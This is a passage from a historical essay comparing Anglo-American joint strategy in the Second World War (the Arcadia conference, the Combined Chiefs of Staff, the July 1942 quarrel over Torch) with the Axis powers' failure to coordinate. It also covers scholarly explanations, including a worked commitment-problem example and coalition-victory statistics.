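On 27 March 1941, the day Matsuoka began his talks with Hitler in Berlin, British and American staff officers in Washington completed a plan for fighting the Axis together. HyperWar's *ABC*, a short list of references to the Washington talks, gives the date. The United States was still neutral, and the British officers wore civilian clothes to avoid attention. Germany and Japan had been formal allies for six months but had held no talks of this kind.

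### The staff talks and the Arcadia conference

British and American officers agreed that Germany was the strongest Axis power and that the war in Europe and the Atlantic would be decisive. If Japan entered the war, the two countries would stay mostly on the defensive in the Pacific until Germany was beaten. Roosevelt never formally approved the officers' report, and it did not commit the United States to fight. But American planners built their own war plan around it, so the two staffs already had an order of priorities when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

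After the attack on Pearl Harbor, many Americans wanted to deal with Japan first. Churchill was also worried that the United States would now keep its weapons for itself, and within days he sailed for Washington with his service chiefs. The conference, code-named Arcadia, lasted from 22 December 1941 to 14 January 1942.

On 31 December the chiefs of both countries confirmed that defeating Germany came first. The State Department's *American-British Grand Strategy*, which they approved, argued that once Germany was defeated, Italy would collapse and Japan's defeat must follow. Other theatres should therefore get "only the minimum of force necessary" to protect vital interests. The allies planned to tighten a ring around Germany during 1942 by supplying the Soviet army, arming Turkey and taking the North African coast, while bombing and blockading Germany itself.

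The chiefs were much vaguer about how their armies would return to Europe. In 1943 the armies might land in western Europe, cross the Mediterranean or advance from Turkey into the Balkans. Both sides could accept this because it put off a choice on which they disagreed. The paper's section on Asia was soon out of date. The chiefs wanted to hold Singapore, Rangoon and the Philippines, but Japan had taken all three by early May 1942.

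The discussions were often practical. The Joint Staff's *The Arcadia Conference* includes the minutes of the first meeting of the service chiefs, on 24 December. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, told the British that American observers thought Britain's defences against invasion "left much to be desired", and that he had no destroyers to spare. Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, asked when American troops could replace the British garrison in Northern Ireland. Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, said the troops were ready but the ships might not be, and the Americans gave Pound the name of the colonel to ask about it.

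The joint planning by Britain and the United States was ordinary staff work, but the Axis powers did very little of it. Japan did not even tell Germany directly about its defeat at Midway.

### The Combined Chiefs of Staff

Arcadia's most lasting result was the Combined Chiefs of Staff. According to an official history on ibiblio, they were responsible for strategy, the broad programme of war requirements, munitions allocation and transport needs, under the direction of the political leaders.

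The Combined Chiefs of Staff sat in Washington. Britain's members were the heads of its army, navy and air force, who normally stayed in London and sent a Joint Staff Mission to represent them. The mission's leading member, John Dill, a former head of the British army, became a close friend of Marshall and could often explain each side to the other before a disagreement grew serious. The American members were Marshall, Admiral Ernest King and Henry Arnold, the head of the army's air forces. Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's own chief of staff, joined them in July 1942.

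The Americans had no committee like the British Chiefs of Staff, so they had to improvise a counterpart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Marshall Foundation's *Arcadia* (2014), a chapter from a biography of Marshall, describes how well prepared the British were after eighteen months of almost daily meetings with Churchill. According to another official history on ibiblio, American planners also lacked regular guidance on their government's foreign policy, which put them at "a serious disadvantage" in drawing up agreements with the British.

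A proposal usually became an order in five steps:

1. One country's planners wrote a paper, or the Combined Chiefs asked for one.
2. A committee of British and American planners studied it and tried to agree on a common text.
3. The Combined Chiefs discussed the paper. They did not decide by majority vote, so each country could block it, and the British mission referred important questions to London.
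4. Roosevelt and Churchill approved the result, changed it or settled what the chiefs could not.
5. The chiefs sent a directive to the commander in the theatre, normally through the military department of the country responsible for it.

The Tripartite Pact's commissions also required unanimity, and they achieved almost nothing. The Combined Chiefs worked under the same rule but were much better placed to compromise. They met twenty times between 23 January and 19 May 1942, according to the Joint Staff's *The Post-Arcadia Conference*. The members ran their countries' armed forces and could carry out what they agreed. When they could not agree, they could turn to Roosevelt and Churchill, who wrote to each other constantly and met several times a year.

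In the spring of 1942 the two governments divided the world into areas of responsibility. The United States took the Pacific, Britain took the Middle East and the Indian Ocean, and they shared Europe and the Atlantic. This resembled the division the Axis had made at 70 degrees east in January, except that the Combined Chiefs kept the right to decide how resources were divided among the areas. They used this right only loosely in the Pacific, where King and the other Americans ran the war largely as they liked. Although the Allies had agreed to put Germany first, at the end of 1942 the US Army had more troops facing Japan than facing Germany.

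### Munitions and shipping

The British and Americans also set up combined boards for munitions, shipping and raw materials at Arcadia, and for food and production in June 1942.

On the last day of the conference, there was a row over a proposal that Roosevelt and Churchill were considering for a munitions board independent of the chiefs of staff, with branches in Washington and London. According to the State Department's *The First Washington Conference*, Marshall met Roosevelt and the president's adviser Harry Hopkins at about five that afternoon, half an hour before the final session. Marshall told Roosevelt that he could not remain responsible for the army if someone else decided where its weapons went, and Hopkins supported him. The British then accepted a board under the Combined Chiefs, at first only as a trial.

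In principle, the allies treated all their finished weapons as a common pool. A board in Washington assigned American production and another in London assigned British production, both following the Combined Chiefs' priorities. This let the British argue that they should get tanks or aircraft because their troops would use them sooner. But most of the weapons in the pool were American, and the US Army kept more of them as it grew.

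The two countries pooled their ships more loosely. Each kept control of its own merchant fleet, and the shipping board arranged exchanges so that, for example, a British liner could carry American soldiers while American freighters brought food to Britain. Roosevelt sometimes made large promises outside the board. In November 1942 he promised Churchill extra ships for British imports without telling his own chiefs, who discovered months later that they had counted on some of the same ships for military operations.

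### Commanding each other's troops

Marshall wanted one commander in each theatre, with authority over every ally's land, sea and air forces. His model was Ferdinand Foch, the French general who had coordinated the Allied armies in France in 1918. The British usually ran a theatre through a committee of three service commanders, but at Arcadia they agreed to try Marshall's idea in South-East Asia. The British general Archibald Wavell took command of American, British, Dutch and Australian forces between Burma and northern Australia. Japan overran most of the area within two months, and Wavell's command was over by the end of February. He had far too few ships and aircraft for unity of command to make much difference.

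In July 1942 the Combined Chiefs of Staff decided that an American would lead the landings in North Africa and answer to them. Dwight Eisenhower, who held the command, mixed British and American staff throughout his headquarters, often giving an American section head a British deputy, or the other way round. His naval commander, Andrew Cunningham, was British.

Orders from London allowed Kenneth Anderson, who led the British First Army, to appeal to his own government if he thought Eisenhower was endangering his troops. After Eisenhower objected, the War Office kept this right but told Anderson to use it only in a grave emergency and to inform Eisenhower first.

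American troops served under British generals too. In February 1943 Harold Alexander became Eisenhower's deputy and took charge of the ground war in Tunisia, just as the Germans were beating an American corps at Kasserine. After that, Alexander had a low opinion of the Americans and wanted to leave most of them out of the final offensive, but Eisenhower insisted that the whole corps take part. Alexander gave it the northern end of the front, and it captured Bizerte in May.

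Relations were sometimes much worse. Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the American armies in Normandy until September 1944, spent the following months demanding to be put back in charge of the ground war. At the end of December, Eisenhower was ready to ask the Combined Chiefs to choose between himself and Montgomery. Montgomery apologised because he could see that they would choose Eisenhower.

### The quarrel of July 1942

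The biggest test of the system came just before Eisenhower was appointed to the North African command. In April 1942 the British accepted Marshall's plan to gather a large army in Britain and invade France in the spring of 1943. The plan also included Sledgehammer, a smaller emergency landing in France in the autumn of 1942, which Marshall thought might be necessary if the Soviet army was about to collapse.

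In June Churchill insisted that there be no substantial landing in France in 1942 unless the troops could stay there and failure in Russia had already demoralised the Germans. Matloff and Snell describe the dispute in detail in *Strategic Planning for Coalition Warfare, 1941-1942*, and ibiblio reproduces the main chapter as *The Elimination of the Alternatives*. By July, they write, the British chiefs had permission to prepare an operation that their government evidently did not intend to launch. The preparations would have tied up about 250,000 tons of shipping and all the landing craft in Britain. On 8 July the British government told Washington that it would not carry out the landing and proposed invading French North Africa instead.

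Marshall read this message to the other American chiefs on 10 July. He thought a North African campaign would use a lot of resources, would settle nothing and would make it impossible to invade France in 1943. If the British insisted on it, he said, the United States should turn to the Pacific and seek a decisive victory over Japan. King, who had never liked sending so much to Europe, readily agreed.

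Marshall was at least partly trying to put pressure on the British. In a separate note to Roosevelt he wrote that his aim was "to force the British into acceptance of a concentrated effort against Germany", but that if this failed he wanted to turn to the Pacific at once. Matloff and Snell think the proposal was consistent with his earlier view that most of the army should fight on one main front at a time, with the Pacific as his second choice. Eisenhower had suggested the same alternative in March. An annotated bibliography entry for Stoler's *The 'Pacific-First' Alternative in American World War II Strategy* (1980) also describes Marshall and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, as favouring the shift.

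Roosevelt tested the idea by asking the chiefs for the complete plan that same afternoon. They had to admit they did not have one. They hurriedly estimated that the army could send only about 40,000 men a month to the Pacific, compared with 100,000 to Britain, because the distances were longer and the bases were poor. Even this estimate assumed that they could use all the ships set aside for the build-up in Britain, and half of those ships were British. They also acknowledged that the change would be bad for the Soviet army.

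On 14 July Roosevelt rejected the proposal. *Roosevelt, Commander in Chief* (Thomas, 2022) reproduces the memorandum in which he called it "exactly what Germany hoped the United States would do following Pearl Harbor". He added that it would send American troops to fight over "a lot of islands" that would not affect the war that year or the next. He signed as commander in chief, a title he seldom used.

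Roosevelt then sent Marshall, King and Hopkins to London. He would not let them threaten the British, but they could try once more to persuade Britain to land in France. If they failed, they had to find somewhere else for American ground troops to fight the Germans in 1942. He wanted an agreement within a week.

The Americans arrived on 18 July and argued for a landing on the Cotentin peninsula, around Cherbourg. It would be permanent, as Churchill had demanded. The British chiefs replied that they could not hold a permanent foothold in France that year. Britain would have had to provide much of the force, so their view was hard to ignore. The Americans conceded on 22 July, and Roosevelt told them to choose from five alternatives, with French North Africa first.

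### What the chiefs agreed and what Roosevelt decided

On 24 July Marshall and King proposed a compromise to the British chiefs, the opening of which is in the Marshall Foundation's *Memorandum to British Chiefs of Staff* (2014). Preparations to invade France in 1943 would continue as long as success by July of that year was reasonably possible. They also proposed to plan a landing in North Africa, but to wait until 15 September, when they would know more about the fighting in Russia, to decide whether it should replace the invasion of France.

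The Combined Chiefs adopted this with some changes as paper CCS 94. Pound, though British, tended to agree with the Americans Marshall and King that the allies could not invade both North Africa in 1942 and France in 1943. Alan Brooke, the head of the British army, and Charles Portal, the head of the air force, thought they could. The British also agreed to release fifteen American air groups from the build-up in Britain, which gave King some forces for the Pacific. The next day the Combined Chiefs named the African operation Torch and agreed that an American would command it.

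Stanley Bruce, Australia's representative in London, told his prime minister in a cable published as *Bruce to Curtin* that the week's contacts were "the greatest step forward" yet towards a common Anglo-American strategy. The Australian government also had reason to welcome the result, because some of the aircraft were going to the Pacific.

But Roosevelt did not want to wait until September. Hopkins, who feared that officers lower down would delay, cabled him to ask for a date. Roosevelt replied that he was delighted with the decision and wanted the landings by 30 October. When the Combined Chiefs met on 30 July, Marshall and King still maintained that nobody had decided on the landings. That evening Roosevelt announced that, as commander in chief, he had decided on Torch and that it now had priority over the build-up in Britain. He had ended Marshall's attempt at delay by "serenely ignoring"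 the terms of CCS 94, in the words of ibiblio's *The Interpretation of CCS 94*, the next chapter of the same history.

The two staffs then spent August arguing about where to land. The British wanted to land far inside the Mediterranean, because they hoped to reach Tunisia within 26 days, ideally 14, before the Germans could send enough troops. The Americans wanted to land at Casablanca, on the Atlantic coast, so that the force would still have a port if Germany or Spain closed the Strait of Gibraltar. Both fears were reasonable, but the Allies did not have enough warships to escort landings everywhere.

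Eisenhower's staff in London produced three outline plans. The first, on 9 August, included Casablanca. Eisenhower and his American officers then accepted the British objections and left Casablanca out of the second plan. Their superiors in Washington thought this plan had a less than even chance of success. Eisenhower was therefore prepared to support the British against his own army's headquarters.

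The chiefs still could not agree, so Roosevelt and Churchill settled the landing places in an exchange of messages between 30 August and 5 September. Roosevelt insisted on Casablanca and Churchill on Algiers. They strengthened the Algiers landing with some of the troops meant for Oran and Casablanca. The Allies landed in all three areas on 8 November. Thomas suggests that Roosevelt wanted action before the congressional elections, but Roosevelt accepted a date five days after them.

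Political leaders made the most important decisions in the quarrel. Roosevelt kept Germany first and insisted on fighting it in 1942, while Churchill's government ruled out invading France that year. Ray Cline concludes in his official history of the US Army's planning staff that the most critical parts of strategy that year developed outside the chiefs' planning system. The Combined Chiefs then had a clear decision to carry out, though Marshall had opposed it. They set up the command, arranged the planning and worked out what the operation would require.

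In the summer of 1942, Roosevelt overruled his chiefs to keep a common plan with Britain. Hitler and Mussolini also overruled some of their senior commanders that summer, but to drop a joint operation against Malta and let Rommel continue into Egypt.

Marshall was right that landing in North Africa would delay the invasion of France. By the end of 1942, American planners had concluded that a decisive invasion was not feasible before mid-1944, according to ibiblio's *After TORCH*. But the British had a good case for waiting. A raid on the French port of Dieppe in August 1942 had ended in heavy losses, and German submarines still threatened the Atlantic convoys until the following spring.

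### The Soviet Union and China

Neither the Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army, nor China had a seat among the Combined Chiefs. In November 1943, during discussions about whether Chinese officers could attend, the American chiefs proposed keeping the body exclusively American and British. In the State Department's *Memorandum by the United States Chiefs of Staff*, they suggested that a "United Chiefs of Staff" representing all four powers meet occasionally. They reasoned that the Soviets and Chinese could not complain about being left out of the Combined Chiefs, because it would in theory be the lesser body. The United Chiefs never became a working organisation.

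Cline (1951) finds in *Washington Command Post* that Britain and the United States fought in "extraordinarily close accord", but that attempts to set up regular military liaison with Moscow had little success. In the chapter *Organizing the High Command for World War II*, available on ibiblio, he writes that American supplies and the officials who handled them were the main tie with the Soviet Union until the armies met in Germany.

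Even Britain and the United States did not always deal with Stalin together. When Molotov visited in the spring of 1942, Roosevelt encouraged him to expect a second front that year, while the British gave him a much more guarded statement. They could hardly have planned with Stalin as they did with each other, because he did not want foreign officers near his front and told his allies little about his operations.

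The summit meetings were more useful. At Tehran, at the end of November 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised to invade France the following May, and Stalin promised an offensive at about the same time. The Western Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, and the main Soviet attack began about two weeks later. The Germans could not move enough troops to stop both. The Allied armies had coordinated their strategy without a common staff, but this coordination did not extend to details. In November 1944 American fighters attacked a Soviet column in Yugoslavia by mistake and killed a general.

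China had even less influence. It was weak and nearly cut off, and had to ask for supplies largely through its diplomats in Washington. The allies recognised Chiang Kai-shek as supreme commander in China, and an American general, Joseph Stilwell, served as his chief of staff. The two men came to detest each other. In September 1944 Roosevelt demanded that Stilwell take command of all Chinese forces, but Chiang refused and had Stilwell recalled. Marshall's principle of a single commander worked with Britain partly because the British had agreed to it and usually held some of the senior posts. But Chiang would have had to hand the army his government depended on to a foreigner he distrusted.

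### The two alliances compared

Britain and the United States met the four tests of a joint strategy far better than the Axis did, though none perfectly. Wada, the Japanese officer whose comments Kagatani summarises, says that they cooperated in operations against both Germany and Japan, whereas the three Axis powers never fought together in any one theatre.

| Test | Germany, Italy and Japan | Britain and the United States |
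|---|---|---|
| Shared plans and priorities | Divided the world into zones in 1942 but never agreed which enemy to defeat first | Agreed in 1941 to defeat Germany first; argued about how, and sent more to the Pacific than planned |
| Shared information | Hid major attacks and defeats from one another | Exchanged plans, intelligence and codebreaking results; the Americans restricted atomic research in 1943 |
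| Pooled resources | Traded some raw materials and technology; Germany supplied Italy as it saw fit | Assigned munitions through combined boards and exchanged shipping, with the United States supplying most of the weapons |
| Common command | None with Japan; in the Mediterranean, Rommel could appeal over his Italian superior to Hitler | Combined Chiefs for general direction, and one commander over both countries' forces in the main European campaigns |

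Part of the Anglo-American advantage came from a shared language rather than from committees. British and American officers could read each other's papers and argue without interpreters. They still misunderstood each other at times. Churchill recalled a long dispute over whether to "table" a paper, which to the British meant discussing it at once and to the Americans meant putting it aside. But German, Italian and Japanese officers had to rely on translation, which made mistakes harder to notice.

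Geography also helped. German submarines made the Atlantic dangerous but never closed it, so the British and Americans could move armies, weapons and staff officers between their countries throughout the war. Germany and Japan had no comparable route, so they could not have pooled tanks and aircraft on the same scale, even with an excellent board to assign them.

Britain also needed American supplies, which gave Churchill a strong reason to compromise. In 1943 and 1944 more than a quarter of the British Empire's munitions came from the United States. Churchill could still refuse to invade France in 1942, when many of the soldiers would have been British. Two years later the Americans had the larger army in France and went ahead with a landing in the south over his objections. But dependence alone does not produce a joint strategy, since Italy relied on Germany for coal, fuel and weapons,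 and Mussolini still hid the date of his attack on Greece from Hitler.

The Combined Chiefs were a wartime arrangement. In July 1945, with Germany beaten and Japan close to defeat, a paper on keeping them after the war came up at Potsdam. The American chiefs replied, in the State Department's *Combined Chiefs of Staff Machinery After the War With Japan*, that it was too early to discuss the question.

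## How historians and political scientists explain the failure

On 10 December 1945 an American prosecutor at Nuremberg told the court that Germany, Italy and Japan had "cemented a full military alliance to achieve world domination" when they signed the Tripartite Pact (International Military Tribunal, *Blue Series*, the published trial record). He was trying to prove a conspiracy, and the pact's promises of new orders in Europe and Asia suited his case. But the prosecution also submitted Hitler's Directive No. 24, which forbade German officers to tell the Japanese about Barbarossa.

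Historians who worked through the captured German files soon came to a very different view. Ernst Presseisen titled the last chapter of his 1958 book on Germany and Japan "alliance without allies", and Johanna Meskill subtitled her 1966 book *The Hollow Alliance*. The German historian Bernd Martin agreed in 1969. Dülffer quotes his conclusion that the allies cooperated successfully only when they were already hopelessly on the defensive. The late gift of German blueprints and the submarine base at Penang fit his conclusion.

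### Did the ceremonies matter?

In *Performing the New Order*, Goeschel (2022) accepts that the Axis powers had no common military strategy but objects to calling their pact a charade. He thinks the separate trials in Nuremberg and Tokyo encouraged historians to study the wars in Europe and Asia apart, and so to lose sight of what the three regimes shared. All three wanted to replace the international order of 1919 with their own empires.

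Most of Goeschel's evidence concerns ceremonies. At the signing in Berlin, the ministers wrote and blotted their signatures slowly for the newsreels. In Dairen, in Japanese-ruled Manchuria, 40,000 people attended a rally that ended outside the Italian and German consulates. Each September the leaders exchanged telegrams, which newspapers printed. Goeschel argues that these displays held the alliance together, because a government that stopped taking part would have lost face and made all three look weaker to their enemies.

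The displays probably did affect the enemy, though not in a way that helped the Axis. They helped Americans who wanted a harder line to present Japan as Hitler's partner. It is less clear that the displays kept the alliance together. Italy's royal government left in September 1943, after only two anniversaries. Germany and Japan had little chance of leaving on good terms because the Allies demanded unconditional surrender.

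The organisers also had to leave out a lot. Before the first anniversary, the head of the German Foreign Ministry's press department wrote that newspapers should stress traditional friendship and avoid mentioning that the allies were not fighting a common war. At the second anniversary, Ribbentrop attacked Roosevelt and Churchill at length but did not mention Stalin, because Japan was at peace with the Soviet Union.

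Work since 2022 has not revived the prosecutors' version. Streltsov's 2024 article returns to the diplomatic bargaining that Goeschel deliberately leaves aside. Hammond's 2026 study of Germany and Italy finds that their forces learned to fight together while their high commands quarrelled. This finding usefully corrects the description of the alliance as "hollow", although it does not apply to Japan.

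Labanca complains that most research on the pact covers only Germany and Japan. This is unfortunate, because Italy is a good test of explanations that seem obvious for Japan.

### Distance and poverty

Germany and Japan were on opposite sides of the world with enemies in between. This severely limited what they could send each other, but it explains much less about their secrecy. Matsuoka talked to Hitler in person in the spring of 1941, and Hitler still hid Barbarossa from him. Germany and Italy shared a border and had liaison officers in each other's capitals, yet Mussolini attacked Greece without telling Hitler the date. If Japan had been as close as Italy, it would have received more machine tools, but Hitler might not have told it much more about his plans.

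Dülffer blames the three powers' selfish ideologies for their lack of a common strategy, but considers their material weakness an even greater problem, because they never became strong enough to threaten the coalition against them. The second point explains why they lost rather than why they had no joint strategy, since a coalition can plan well and still lose to a richer one.

Shortages made joint planning harder for the Axis, since every tank that Germany sent to Libya was one fewer for Russia. But shortages can also push allies together. Britain was desperately short of ships and weapons in 1941, which made it more willing to compromise with the United States. Italy was just as dependent on Germany, but Mussolini still wanted a war of his own. Shortages therefore cannot explain both cases without some account of what the governments wanted.

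### What they were fighting for

Political scientists have suggested that some war aims are easier to share than others. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, 2015) proposes that democracies win wars largely because they fight in bigger and stronger coalitions, and that their aims may be easier for the winners to divide. Good Authority's *Hey China, this is why democracies beat autocracies in a fight* explains that everyone can use open sea lanes, but allies who conquer a province have to divide it.

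The Axis powers were fighting for territory, and they quarrelled about it in Romania and over the raw materials of Southeast Asia. But they mostly wanted different territory, and in January 1942 Hitler accepted Japan's proposed dividing line across Asia without changes. They therefore found dividing the spoils less difficult than the theory suggests. They found it much harder to agree on which enemy to fight first, because Germany's main enemy was the Soviet Union, Italy's was Britain, and Japan was fighting China and then the United States.

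This explanation applies to Italy as well as Japan. In the Mediterranean, Italy needed German aircraft and fuel that Hitler wanted for the war against Russia, and neither a shorter distance nor a better staff would have removed that conflict. Labanca remarks that the three countries agreed mainly on what they opposed.

Countries with different aims can still form a joint strategy. Marshall and the British chiefs disagreed bitterly in July 1942, and the Soviet Union wanted a very different Europe from Churchill and Roosevelt. But all three countries urgently needed to defeat Germany, and each gained when another killed German soldiers. Japan had no comparable interest in the defeat of the Soviet Union once it had decided to expand into Southeast Asia.

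### Hitler's view of the Japanese

According to Dülffer, Hitler repeatedly said in private that the Japanese, as Asians, were basically inferior to Germans. But he also believed that other peoples could keep themselves racially pure, and he took fighting spirit as the best sign of it. After Japan entered the war, he spoke of Germany and Japan as two nations of soldiers without equal in the world. He claimed that there were two Japans, one capitalist and pro-British and the other belonging to the samurai, just as there were two Germanys.

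The historian Till Koltermann argued in 2009 that Hitler's contempt for the Japanese turned during the war into real admiration for them as equals. Dülffer calls this "far too simple, if not basically wrong". According to Kagatani's summary, the German historian Gerhard Hirschfeld says that Hitler was both a racist and a realist and wavered between the two. Hirschfeld's view fits the record best. Within about a month of accepting the line that put most of India in Japan's zone, Hitler was privately lamenting the fall of Singapore. In May 1942, Goeschel notes, he told his entourage that he saw the alliance in strategic terms, though historians have questioned how reliable the records of his table talk are.

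Racism probably made Hitler readier to believe that he could beat the Soviet Union without Japanese help. But racism, like distance, is a poor general explanation of the failure because it does not account for Germany's secrecy towards Italy. Hitler treated his allies much the same whatever he thought of their race. He personally admired Mussolini, but he told him of the occupation of the Czech lands only at the last minute, and Keitel avoided Badoglio's questions about the Soviet Union in November 1940.

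Hitler's racism towards the peoples of the Soviet Union mattered more, because it ruled out peace with Stalin, the one change that could have brought German and Japanese priorities together. Dülffer thinks the three powers could have seriously challenged their enemies only if Germany had stopped treating the Soviet Union as its main enemy, which he says would have required National Socialism without National Socialists. Japan's leaders had their own ideology of leading Asia against Western rule, but it didn't help them understand why Hitler would refuse a sensible bargain with Moscow.

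Dülffer also observes that the cult of Germanic and samurai heroism became strongest after Germany and Japan had both suffered major defeats. By then it was largely a substitute for the help that neither country could give the other.

### A treaty meant to deter

Kyoichi Tachikawa, a Japanese military historian whose comments Kagatani reports, points out that the Tripartite Pact was meant for keeping the United States out of the war, never for fighting one. It failed when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. His colleague Ryoichi Tobe adds that the pact was directed against a threat that might arise, while Japan's other twentieth-century alliances, with Britain, Manchukuo and later the United States, were made against threats that already existed.

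This explains quite well why the pact contained no war plan. But it does not explain the military agreement of January 1942, when Germany, Italy and Japan were all fighting the Americans. They could have chosen a common enemy then, but instead they drew a line on the map to divide their areas of operation. The Pact of Steel is also hard to explain this way, because Germany and Italy had designed it for war, with a duty to fight and standing commissions, yet Italy stayed out when war began three months later.

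### Dictatorship

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, argued that a country's form of government hardly matters to whether it wins its wars. In *The Power of Democratic Cooperation*, the political scientist Ajin Choi disputes Desch's claim that democratic allies are no likelier than others to win, and gives two reasons why they should be. Democratic leaders usually can't change a policy without the consent of other people, called veto players, so they find it harder to abandon a promise. Democracies also conduct more of their politics in the open, so their allies can see a change coming.

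Hitler fits Choi's argument well. Nobody in Germany could stop him from signing a treaty with Stalin in 1939 or from breaking it in 1941, and very few people knew beforehand. Japan fits less well because it had many veto players. The army could bring down a cabinet and the navy could hold up a treaty, but they mainly stopped the government from making firm promises and did little to help it keep any. Foreigners also had trouble finding out who would decide, particularly when Oshima was giving them his own version.

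Dictatorships can cooperate when it suits them. Stalin attacked Japan on the schedule he had promised at Yalta, breaking his neutrality pact with Japan. Democratic allies can be slow to trust each other. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022), in *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, describe how Britain sent its army to France in 1914 with orders that its commander never serve under an allied general. The French commander had to visit British headquarters and plead for help before the Battle of the Marne. The two countries accepted a single commander, Foch, only in the spring of 1918, when a German offensive nearly broke their front.

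Dictatorship therefore seems to have made the Axis powers less reliable without making cooperation impossible. It also failed to give Germany a settled policy. Hirschfeld found that Hitler was vague and indecisive about the future of occupied Europe, where rival German organisations competed to carry out uncoordinated plans. An ally trying to plan jointly with Germany would have had trouble finding out what it intended.

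### Deception and trust

Hitler deceived Japan in August 1939 because he had found a better deterrent, and later deceptions followed from similar conflicts of interest. The surprises of 1939 and 1941 then gave each government reason to tell the others less, and this mistrust made the conflicts harder to settle.

Junichiro Shoji, in comments that Kagatani summarises, sees in Japan's leaders a mixture of too much trust in Germany and too little. Japan's plan for ending the Pacific war assumed a German victory in Europe, so its leaders more or less had to believe in one. Yet in September 1943 a section of the army general staff wrote that Japan might have to sacrifice its ties with Germany and Italy to avoid war with the Soviet Union. Tobe, by contrast, finds no evidence that Japan ever seriously considered ending the pact, and calls the Japanese faithful to it almost to excess. Both accounts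 may be right, since the staff section's note was not a government decision.

Tobe also argues that Japan's alliances with Britain and the United States lasted partly because people on both sides built personal networks through which they could adapt the alliances to new needs. He sees no such network in the Tripartite Pact, which had little time to mature and in which Germany took little interest. Oshima had long known Ribbentrop and often saw Hitler, but he could not commit his own government, and he sometimes misinformed both sides. Dill and Marshall, by contrast, were useful to their alliance because each could explain his country's position honestly and then help to change it.

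### The commitment problem

Governments that want to cooperate may still fail to do so because neither can rely on the other's promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both governments would gain from a bargain, but one has to act first, and the other then has a reason to back out.

Suppose Germany and Japan are each deciding whether to fight the Soviet Union. In this illustrative example, Soviet defeat is worth 20 points to Germany, which wants land, and 10 to Japan, which wants a safe northern border. Each loses 6 points by fighting. The chance of winning is 90 per cent if both fight, 50 per cent if only Germany does, and 10 per cent if only Japan does. If both fight, Japan can expect 90 per cent of 10, minus 6, which is 3 points. The other results follow in the same way.

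| | Japan fights | Japan stays neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany fights** | Germany 12, Japan 3 | Germany 4, Japan 5 |
| **Germany stays out** | Germany 2, Japan −5 | Germany 0, Japan 0 |

Germany does better by fighting, whether or not Japan fights. Japan knows this, and prefers to stay neutral and get 5 points while Germany fights alone. Germany gets 4 points, making a total of 9, although the two would get 15 between them if they fought together.

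Germany could promise Japan help worth 4 points, such as ships or support against the United States, if Japan joins in. Both would then be better off, with 8 points for Germany and 7 for Japan. But if the help is due after the Soviet defeat, Germany will no longer need Japan and can save 4 points by breaking its promise. Japan should accept only if it thinks Germany is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its promise. At exactly 50 per cent, Japan expects 3 points from joining plus half of the promised 4, which equals the 5 points it gets from neutrality.

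Giving Japan the 4 points in advance would not solve the problem, because Japan could then break the agreement by keeping them and staying neutral. Japan would get 9 instead of 7, and Germany would be left with nothing.

Two allies can reduce the risk of being cheated by exchanging help in small instalments, so that neither has much to gain from cheating at any one time. American supplies reached the Soviet Union month by month while the Soviet army was fighting, so the two governments did not need to trust each other very much. Germany and Japan could not easily have done the same, since the Soviet Union controlled the railway between them and the Allies were attacking their ships.

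The example resembles Hitler's offer to Oshima in July 1941. Japan would have had to fight first and trust Hitler to carry out the rest of the offer, three weeks after he had invaded the Soviet Union without formally telling Japan.

But mistrust may not have been what prevented a bargain. If Japan loses more than 12 points by fighting the Soviet Union, instead of 6, Germany cannot gain enough from Japanese help to make up for Japan's loss, and no bargain would work even between honest governments. Japan's losses probably would have been very high, given its war in China and its shortage of oil. The commitment problem also does little to explain the lack of cooperation in the spring of 1941, when Hitler did not want Japanese help against the Soviet Union and so never tried to bargain for it.

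It better explains the negotiations of 1940, when Japan did not trust Hitler enough to make a firm promise to fight, even though such a promise might have frightened the Americans more.

### What the statistics show

Several political scientists have tested whether a coalition's organisation affects its chances of winning. Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, studied 188 sides in wars between states since 1816, splitting the largest wars into separate theatres. He sorted the sides by how much control over their forces the partners gave up, then estimated each group's chance of victory, allowing for relative strength, who attacked first, and the number of states and democracies on each side.

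| Command | How it works | Estimated chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | A state fights alone, or several fight without a joint plan | 21% |
| Independent commands | Partners agree a plan but run their own forces | 33% |
| Joint command | A group of commanders directs the war together | 49% |
| Unified command | One commander directs all the forces in battle | 63% |

Each step up this scale roughly doubles the odds of winning, but the estimates are imprecise. The difference made by any single step, such as from joint to unified command, could easily be due to chance. Only the larger differences are fairly reliable, especially the one between a unified command and no coalition. Morey (2020), in *Centralized command and coalition victory*, also concludes that coalitions generally win more often when their members give up more control.

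Morey's model also partly supports Choi. In the model, adding a democracy to a side raises its odds of victory by a little over a third, while adding any other state lowers them by about the same proportion. These are averages over very different wars, and they don't apply to every ally. Britain and the United States would clearly not have done better without the Soviet Union, although it was not a democracy.

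Such results are hard to apply to the Axis. Morey does not count Germany and Japan as a coalition, because he finds no integrated cooperation between them, so his figures cannot measure how much a joint command would have helped them. He does count Germany and Italy in Greece as a joint command, which seems generous, since Italy attacked alone and the German directive left coordination to future discussions. His method generally records the closest cooperation a coalition reached at any time. This could exaggerate the benefits of central command if coalitions that are already winning have more time to organise. In 1918, for example, Foch took command just as American troops were arriving in large numbers.

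Cappella Zielinski and Grauer studied 492 major battles in 62 wars between 1900 and 2003. They found that forces from several partners fighting together won almost 54 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for forces fighting alone. Recent experience together made a larger difference. Coalitions in which at least two partners had recently fought together won nearly 60 per cent of their battles, compared with 40 per cent for other coalitions. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a simple comparison, and partners who lose badly in their first battle may not fight a second.

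Some scholars include the Axis in the early battles in North Africa among the experienced coalitions that won. This agrees with Hammond's finding about cooperation at lower levels, but it also shows that we can infer little about a coalition's strategy from its success in battle. German and Italian troops won at Tobruk while their governments were giving up the plan to take Malta.

More centralized command may not always be better. In *Organizing for performance*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2020) argue that a command structure has to suit what each partner contributes, so that it uses everyone's forces well and discourages partners from leaving the work to others. They tested this on British and French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second. Their argument is a plausible explanation for Axis problems in the Mediterranean, where German troops formally served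 under Italian commanders even though Germany was the stronger partner.

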